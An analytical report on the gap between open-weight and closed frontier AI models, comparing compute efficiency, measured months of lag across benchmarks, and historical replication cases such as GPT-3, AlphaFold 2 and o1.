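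The log-odds calculated from the models' scores rose by about 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and V3. (The published table gives 2.5, the total from the main analysis.) The study attributes 1.5 of the rise to compute. With Epoch AI's figure for V3 and the same slope, compute's contribution falls to about 0.5, and better methods, data and other factors account for most of the rise. A full correction would recalculate compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the data and refit the slope, which could move the estimate in either direction.

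Another way to estimate a closed model's compute is from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fitted curves to models with known compute, then used the curves to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores is circular when the aim is to measure a knowledge gap. Suppose a closed laboratory's methods make its training compute three times as effective. Its model will score like an ordinary model trained with three times the compute, so the estimate will be three times too high and the comparison will show no advantage. In one of Epoch AI's tests, this method put DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, at 4.6 times its true compute. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any analysis that relates benchmarks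 to compute.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B appear closely matched. They came out a month apart in 2024 and are within a point of each other on the ECI, and Epoch AI currently estimates their compute at $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, respectively. But Epoch AI based an earlier estimate for the Claude model, $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, on benchmark scores. That figure is close to Llama's, but this method would tend to produce similar compute estimates for models with similar scores, whether or not Anthropic had better techniques.

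### Reasoning models and the compute the formula misses

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not record the compute these models use while answering. When they included them, the shares of variation stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale. The data end in March 2025, when the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores closed, so they exclude most of the reasoning models that now lead the field.

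Reasoning training improves scores while adding little training compute. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 6% more compute than its base, V3, but scores 6.7 ECI points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to using 5.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough figure of 10× for how much reasoning techniques can reduce pretraining compute. Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one would therefore show a large efficiency gap, even if both developers knew the same methods.

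The formula of six times parameters times tokens also becomes less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts at each task and the count of training tokens omits this work. According to Epoch AI, most developers before September 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Omitting that much compute barely affects a multiplier, but the omission would matter more for a laboratory that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

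The formula also does not count the experiments behind a recipe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Leaving experiments out is correct for measuring the knowledge gap, because the definition holds fixed only the resources for one run. But it means a high multiplier may result from a large research budget.

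Epoch AI points out that when a laboratory uses a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger one. Leaving it out makes the smaller model look more efficient.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 against GPT-5

DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model V3.2 scores 146.5 on Epoch AI's ECI, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scores 150.0 with an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 16 times as much compute. The margins of error of the two scores overlap, and DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model "performs comparably to GPT-5".

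At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, DeepSeek could close the 3.5-point gap with 2.5 times as much compute, for a total of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. That is a sixth of GPT-5's estimated total, so the multiplier $m$ that defines the knowledge gap is about 0.16. A value below 1 means that the open developer gets more from its compute. The 9-point rate comes from older models without reasoning training. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models give a rate of about 4 points, which would raise $m$ to 0.4.

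Taken at face value, then, OpenAI has no advantage in knowledge over DeepSeek and may even be behind. There are several other explanations.

GPT-5's compute could be much lower than the estimate. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative", meaning it has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31 of the true value, and its V3.2 figure "likely", meaning it has the same chance of being within a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of GPT-5's compute to V3.2's could be anywhere from 0.25 to about 1,000. GPT-5 probably used more compute, but the efficiency gap would disappear if the estimate for GPT-5 were only six times too high.

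DeepSeek V3.2 also came out nearly four months after GPT-5, so its developers could draw on newer research. This probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even if the compute needed for a given score fell tenfold every year, it would fall only about twofold in four months. In other pairs in Epoch AI's data, the two models came out within weeks of each other, which also makes the release date an unlikely explanation.

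| Model from a closed laboratory | Model from an open developer | Open developer's release | Compute ratio | ECI difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 weeks earlier | 9× | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 4 weeks later | 115× | +0.5 |
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 2 weeks later | 104× | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17 weeks later | 16× | +3.5 |
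| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 2 weeks earlier | 1× | −5.0 |

In the first four rows, the closed model scores slightly higher but used far more training compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, an increase of less than 3× would account for its lead. The compute ratios all depend on estimates for closed models, but the errors in those estimates would have to be large and mostly in the same direction to reverse the pattern.

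The last row largely avoids the problem, because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that training it took $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and rates this estimate as confident, meaning within a factor of three. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used about the same amount, came out earlier and scores five points higher, a lead equivalent to 3.6 times more compute. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the true lead could be much smaller. OpenAI may also have kept its best methods out of a model that competitors can inspect, so the comparison could considerably understate what OpenAI knew.

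Benchmark scores may overstate open models' capabilities. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Distillation could also raise an open model's scores. A single ECI score can hide weaknesses that more compute would fix. In a passage of the V3.2 paper reproduced in a *Bluesky Thread* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that its model has less world knowledge than leading closed models and attributes this to using less training compute.

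According to the same passage, however, V3.2 usually has to generate more tokens to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If that also holds against GPT-5, DeepSeek is making up for some of the compute it saved in training by using more for each answer, and an equal-compute comparison would have to count both. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) does part of this by comparing accuracy on five benchmarks with the compute each open model uses to answer. Extending the method to GPT-5 would require the number of parameters active for each token, which OpenAI has not published.

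## How many months open models are behind

Recent estimates of the replication lag put the leading open-weight models about three to ten months behind closed frontier models. The estimates use different benchmarks and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. Researchers can calculate the lag from benchmark scores and release dates alone, whereas comparisons at equal compute rely on estimates of closed models' compute that can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

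### Defining the lag

Let $F_c(s)$ be the best score among closed models available on date $s$, and $\theta_o(t)$ the best score among open models available on date $t$. The lag on date $t$ is

$$L(t) = t - \max\{s \le t : \theta_o(t) \text{ has caught up with } F_c(s)\}$$

Open models are behind by the number of months since the best closed model was last no better than today's best open model.

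For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, at 150.0, was the top closed model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 would have led until that release, so it was five months behind when it came out. Measuring from the release of GPT-5, the last leading closed model that Kimi K2.6 outscores, would give a lag of more than eight months from the same scores.

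The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. No open model had overtaken Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the lag is only 52 days if measured to that date.

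This makes the average lag over all days longer than the average lag at release. If every new open leader arrives with a lag of $L_0$ and leads for $\tau$ months, the average over all days is $L_0 + \tau/2$. With a new leader every three months, the difference is a month and a half.

### When an open model counts as caught up

Benchmark scores are noisy, so a small lead may mean nothing. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI dealt with this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result many times on randomly altered copies of the data to see how much it moves. The calculation goes as follows:

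1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score.
2. Draw a random sample from the full set of benchmark results, of the same size as the original. Some results appear twice and others drop out. Refit the ECI to this sample, which gives every model a slightly different score.
3. Repeat this many times. In each sample, compare the open model's score with the score that each past leader gets in the same sample.
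4. Treat the open model as having caught up with a past leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.
5. Find the most recent date on which the leader was a model that passes this test, and count the days since then. Average the result over all the days.

The answer is four months. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the old leader's, the answer is six.

Kimi K2.6 is an example of how the looser rule can shorten the lag. GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed leader from December 2025, scores 2.6 points higher. If Kimi beats it in 5% of the samples, the two count as level, and the lag is measured from early February 2026, when the next closed leader appeared. Kimi's lag at release would then be about two and a half months instead of five.

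Step 3 compares scores within the same sample because resampling seems to shift many models' scores together. The uncertainty ranges of most leading models extend about 8 points above their score but only 3 below, which suggests that some samples raise the whole group's scores. Kimi K2.6's range reaches 159, above GPT-5.5's score of 158, but GPT-5.5 may still be ahead in nearly every sample.

The 5% rule favors the open model because a closed model counts as better only when it is clearly better. Noisier data therefore produce a shorter lag, and an open model can appear to catch up with a recent leader just because it has few benchmark results. A rule that required the open model to win 95% of the samples would have the opposite bias and give a lag of more than six months. The six-month figure is more natural if the question is which model is probably better.

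The difference between the two rules may shrink in future. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The two had scored 169 and 166 in October, so a model about three points behind can now fail the 5% test. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

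Other comparisons rely on judgement. SemiAnalysis treats DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as having matched GPT-4o, with a composite score of 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5, which makes the lag about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page, uses a different index and compares V3 with the earliest closed model at the same level. That model is Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months.

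### The measurements

| Measurement | Date | Rule for catching up | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Oct 2025 | Average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of samples | 4 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | May 2026 | Higher best estimate | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | Crosses the same score threshold | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | Crosses the same score threshold | 8–10 |
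| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | July 2026 | Similar performance | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Sept 2026 | Similar performance | 7 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | Oct 2026 | Between two closed models' scores | 6–7 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Dec 2026 | First closed model at or above the score | 3 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | Dec 2026 | First closed model at or above the score | 6 |

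The two cybersecurity rows come from different tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), scores 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in mid-October, but it had been out since at least mid-September, so its lag at release was shorter.

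The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and describes two kinds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on these tasks. In the second, the model has to carry out a long attack in a simulated network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 and kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, where it stalled, having got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

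Several groups, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, so it is possible to compare different measurements of the same open model.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
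| CAISI, cyber capabilities | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 |

Changing only the test can double the measured lag. AISI considers its long attacks weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. If the second explanation is right, open models are further behind on long autonomous work than on single questions, and an index made mostly of short questions won't show this extra lag.

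It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second is an average over five months. The matching figures in ECI points, 7 and 8, are not safely comparable either, because Epoch AI described 7 points as roughly the gap between o3 and GPT-5, and those models are less than 3 points apart in its May 2026 data. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity has narrowed from the six to ten months it was through most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the lag narrowing, from a peak of almost ten months at DeepSeek-V3. The comparison across public and private benchmarks finds that the lag was shortest around DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. DeepSeek released those two models less than a month apart, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Raschka's series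 shows no clear trend in the lags at release, which are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag also depends on which open models are counted. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi. Epoch AI puts the lag at up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

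The measurements above show how far behind the best model with downloadable weights is. The lag for fully open recipes needs to be measured separately. Every fully open model also has downloadable weights, so on any given index and date, the best fully open model is at least as far behind as the best open-weight model, and could be much further behind.

### Why public and private benchmarks disagree

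A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, but the organisers of a private one withhold them so that developers cannot train on them.

The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. The result uses about 110 of these gaps, each dated to the release of the open model. The researchers threw out a data point if a model that would probably have crossed first had not been tested on that benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers reviewed them and overruled some.

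This rule measures how long a gap lasted, which can be longer than the newest open model's own lag. When an open model passes several thresholds at once, it closes old gaps along with recent ones. For example, Kimi K2.5 closed one gap of about ten months on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, though the model itself was not that far behind. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But the researchers applied the same rule to public and private benchmarks, so it cannot easily explain why the results on the two differ.

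One explanation is that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks. They may leave test questions in the training data, or train them on similar tasks and keep whichever version scores best. Closed developers can do the same, so tuning shortens the measured lag only if open developers do more of it. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap for this reason.

The difference between public and private lags fits that explanation, but at least four other things could produce it:

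- The two groups of benchmarks cover different skills. All three benchmarks that the comparison classes as reasoning are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as tuning.
- Organisers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.
- Some private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of the maths benchmark FrontierMath, and the organisers of ARC-AGI send questions to closed models through the developers' own services. Any leak there would help the closed side.
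- Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

The second and third of these lengthen the lag mainly on private benchmarks, so the difference of about four months is probably too high an estimate of how much tuning for public benchmarks contributes.

GLM-5.2's results are a partial check on whether tuning explains its high place on a public index. If tuning were the main reason, the model should do much worse on tests that a government institute runs itself. It was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and 3.4 months behind on the index, which suggests that tuning had little effect. CAISI's overall assessment put it six months behind, so tuning could have had a larger effect. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it used third-party hosts and made no special effort to get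 the models' best performance.

Open models compare less well with closed ones on unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, such as data analysis and short research reports. Closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, and open-weight models struggled even with those. Tuning could explain this, but a model that is six months behind would also struggle. Without results for older closed models, the experiment can't show how many months behind open models are.

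A direct test would need two sets of questions of equal difficulty, one public and one private. With $S$ for the average score, the effect of extra tuning by open developers is

$$(S_o^{\text{public}} - S_o^{\text{private}}) - (S_c^{\text{public}} - S_c^{\text{private}})$$

A positive value would mean that open models lose more than closed ones when the questions are new. Equal difficulty is hard to arrange. Epoch AI tried something similar by testing models on the video game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games on the original's hardest setting and 35% on the sequel's, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison cannot measure how much familiarity with the original helped.

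Private benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. Their tasks have checkable answers, and developers can train on similar tasks. Closed laboratories also learn from large numbers of paying customers, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that they will apply reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. If they do, the lag on everyday work could be longer than any benchmark shows, though part of the closed laboratories' advantage would come from access to users rather than knowledge.

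### Release dates and unreleased models

A laboratory has a capability before it releases it. Suppose the closed laboratory holds its model for $h_c$ months after reaching a given level, and the open developer holds its own for $h_o$ months. Subtracting each delay from the release date gives

$$L_{\text{capability}} = L_{\text{release}} + h_c - h_o$$

If the closed laboratory waits three months and the open developer one, a measured lag of four months is really six.

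These delays can be as long as the lag. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the version that customers could use on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The two versions may not have been identical. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners only 13 days before its public release.

Some models never get a general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and offered it only to selected defenders of critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication, that comparable models "have now arrived". This is a loose standard for catching up, since GLM-5.3 is still 5 points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The five months are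 also counted from the announcement, and Anthropic must have had the model for some time before that.

Raschka counts only models that the public can use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A model that outsiders cannot test has no score, so none of these calculations can count it towards the closed frontier. If closed laboratories stopped releasing models, open developers would pass the last public one and the measured lag would fall to zero, even if the laboratories had better models internally. A shrinking lag could therefore mean that open developers are catching up or that closed laboratories are withholding more models.

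Open developers also hold models back. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has sold others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Alibaba may therefore know more than its downloadable models show, which would make $h_o$ larger and partly cancel the effect. For most models, nobody outside the laboratories knows either delay. The delay is probably longer for closed developers, because laboratories have the most reason to restrict their strongest models. If so, the published lags are too short.

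### What a delay implies about knowledge

Open models could be four months behind even if their developers knew as much as closed developers. An open developer might understand a new method the day it appears but wait four months for enough chips. The lag would be the same if the developer had the chips but took four months to work out the method, so distinguishing the two causes requires evidence about compute.

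Even so, a lag can set a limit on how old the missing knowledge is. Suppose an open model matches a closed model released five months earlier while using less training compute, as the equal-compute comparisons suggest is common. The open developer's methods must then be at least as efficient overall as those used for the closed model. Any net advantage the closed laboratory still has must come from methods it did not use in that model, most of them presumably newer.

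The inference fails if the open developer trained on a closed model's outputs, if tuning inflated the scores, or if the closed laboratory was already keeping better methods for an unreleased model. It also limits only the age of the advantage, not its size. A laboratory five months ahead might have used that time to find one method as useful as doubling its compute, or several small ones that together add almost nothing.

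## Dividing the delay between getting compute and finding the method

A shortage of compute has delayed some followers of the leading laboratories, while others had to work out the method first. The cost of compute seems to have delayed copies of OpenAI's GPT-3 more than secrecy did. Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than lack of compute for academics trying to match DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and for other laboratories trying to match OpenAI's o1, and in both cases a rival came close within seven months.

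### Why the steps do not add up

After a closed laboratory releases a model with a new ability, a follower has to get through six steps before it can release an equivalent:

1. Learn that the result is possible.
2. Work out the method.
3. Obtain enough compute.
4. Run experiments to get the method working.
5. Train the final model.
6. Release it.

Some of these can overlap. A company can order chips while its researchers are still working out the method, but it needs both before serious experiments can start. If everything else happens in sequence, the lag is

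$$L = t_{\text{learn}} + \max(t_{\text{method}},\, t_{\text{compute}}) + t_{\text{experiments}} + t_{\text{training}} + t_{\text{release}}$$

Suppose a follower needs one month to learn of the result, four to work out the method, six to get the compute, two for experiments, two for training and one for release. The steps add up to 16 months, but the lag is only 12 because the follower works out the method while waiting for the compute.

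| What the follower gets on day one | Lag in months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | – |
| The method | 12 | 0 |
| The compute | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

This follower needs six months to get the chips and four to find the method, and the two waits overlap. Giving it the method at the start would save no time, because it would still be waiting for the chips. Giving it the chips would save two months, because it would still need four to find the method. Giving it both would save all six, so four of those months have no single cause. If the two times were reversed, the method alone would save two months and the chips alone would save none.

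Experiments complicate the split in the opposite way, because knowledge and chips can both shorten them. They take roughly as long as the compute they need divided by the compute available each month. If the follower knew in advance which half of its experiments would fail, it could skip those and finish the rest in one month instead of two. Doubling its chips would have the same effect. Doing both would save a month and a half, less than the two months that the separate savings add up to. A complete recipe can help a follower that is short of chips because it removes experiments, while a bare description of the method may not.

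### GPT-3 and the cost of copying it

The most detailed breakdown of a real lag is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier from 2022. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models and consulted about 30 experts. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by that December, but Meta was the first developer that succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3. It released its copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3.

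| Cottier's estimate (90% range) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute cost including experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. According to Cottier, Meta's Nvidia A100 chips have 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100s OpenAI used and rented for a similar price. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, against 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilization give a saving of 5.6×, although developers may not measure utilization in the same way. Better software and engineering probably explain some of the higher utilization, so part of the apparent saving from cheaper compute comes from knowledge.

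Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as the raw training text. Salaries don't measure how hard it is to find people who can do the work, but Cottier also estimates how far money can replace them. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, copying GPT-3 would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it. A developer short of both money and skill could therefore have ended its delay by getting more of either, so blaming the delay on one of them is arbitrary.

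The missing know-how looks minor in these case studies. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing a model's training settings saves a copier about 8% of its total compute. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks, and delayed EleutherAI, a research collective that tried to copy GPT-3 and ended up with a smaller model, by about two months. But OpenAI had already published GPT-3's architecture, training process and settings. The estimates cover only what was left to discover, so they can't show how long Meta would have needed if OpenAI had kept everything secret, as closed laboratories mostly do now.

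Compute also looks less decisive when Meta's 23-month delay is split into steps. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, and Meta published about four months later. About 16 months had therefore passed before the project began. A company of Meta's size could presumably have paid for a $12 million training run in 2020, so much of the delay may have come from Meta deciding late that a copy was worth making.

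Cottier similarly concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They were not convinced that such models would be useful or that making them larger would bring predictable gains. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier research on scaling, another developer would have taken about six more months to find either result, with a range of one to 18 months.

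The measured lag depends on which models count as copies of GPT-3 and which date is used for each. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so a lag measured between publications would be 19 months instead of seven. OPT-175B only just met the study's standard for matching GPT-3, with accuracy about two percentage points lower across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later wrote that a fresh study would probably not class it as a successful replication. Without it, the lag would be longer than 23 months. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

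### AlphaFold 2 and o1

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, around 1% of GPT-3's total, so compute was a much lower barrier. For months, DeepMind released only an outline of the method. Outsiders knew that a single network predicted the finished structure from the sequences of the protein and its relatives. They also knew that it used attention, the mechanism behind language models, and a component that handles rotations in space consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or which training techniques DeepMind had used.

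According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold from that outline within seven months. The team published on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind released the full method. On a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The outline was enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the unpublished details may explain the remaining gap.

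Whether they explain all of it depends on how much compute RoseTTAFold used. Epoch AI estimates $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total, based on four weeks of training on 64 V100 chips. That estimate implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, but Cottier uses 125 trillion for the same chip. At Cottier's figure, with the same assumed efficiency, RoseTTAFold would have used about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2, and a shortage of compute could not explain its lower score.

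OpenAI's o1 was harder for other labs to reproduce because OpenAI had said little about its training. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and speculatively guesses $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. If these estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek got a similar result with about a tenth of the compute, and the delay came mostly from working out the method and making it run.

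Four months may still be a poor estimate of how long that took. DeepSeek could have started working on reasoning before September 2024, and so needed longer than four months. It could also have had a working method well before it released R1. Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, the basic method was easy for a well-equipped laboratory to find once it knew where to look, and DeepSeek took longer for another reason, such as having fewer chips or doing a more thorough training run.

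### What it is worth to know that something works

A rival's success can speed up a follower even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a research programme costs 10 million dollars and would be worth 40 million if it succeeded. A company that thinks it has a 20% chance of success would expect a return of 8 million and turn it down. Once a competitor has shown the result is possible, the company might raise its estimate to 80%, which would raise the expected return to 32 million. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put real effort into an idea after someone else has proved it works.

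That kind of news changes the decision to start, but researchers still don't know which approach works. If five approaches are equally plausible and each takes three months to test, trying them in turn until one works takes nine months on average. That average stays the same if researchers learn only that one of the five works, but falls to three months if they learn which one.

GPT-3's rivals mainly needed the first kind of information, since the method was public and DeepMind and Google had the means to use it. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the company had already started scaling up its language models and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push, so GPT-3 was only part of the reason for Gopher. The builders of RoseTTAFold and R1 also had some of the second kind. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2's general design, and anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before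 answering. None of the three cases shows how fast a follower would be if it knew only that a result was possible.

This information affects the knowledge gap only before a model is released, because every competitor knows what the model can do once customers can use it. Before then, rivals may not know that there is anything to copy, and the learning step can last as long as the closed laboratory keeps the model secret.

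### Who has the compute, and what they spend it on

Closed laboratories now have a very large advantage in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, according to Epoch AI. That was about 29 times the $141 million MiniMax spent and 19 times the $216 million Zhipu AI spent over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though that total presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

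Chip counts show a similar gap. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, about half of them for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000.

DeepSeek may have far fewer chips. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting at which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. According to the minutes, DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute, trails them by 12 to 18 months, and attributes differences in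 talent and model quality to the difference in compute.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended a funding round days after comments widely attributed to Liang spread online. The suspension is consistent with a genuine leak but does not prove one. Liang would also have had a reason to blame compute, because investors' money can buy chips more easily than it can buy ideas.

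Having fewer or slower chips lengthens the experiments more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their research and training budgets. They took the Chinese companies' totals from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of final runs from the models each company released. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

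| Company and period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5,000M | 9.6% | $480M | $4,520M |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216M | 12.3% | $27M | $189M |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141M | 22.6% | $32M | $109M |

The last column includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 41 times as much on everything else. Between OpenAI and Zhipu AI, the ratios are 18 and 24. Comparing only final runs therefore understates how much more OpenAI can afford to try.

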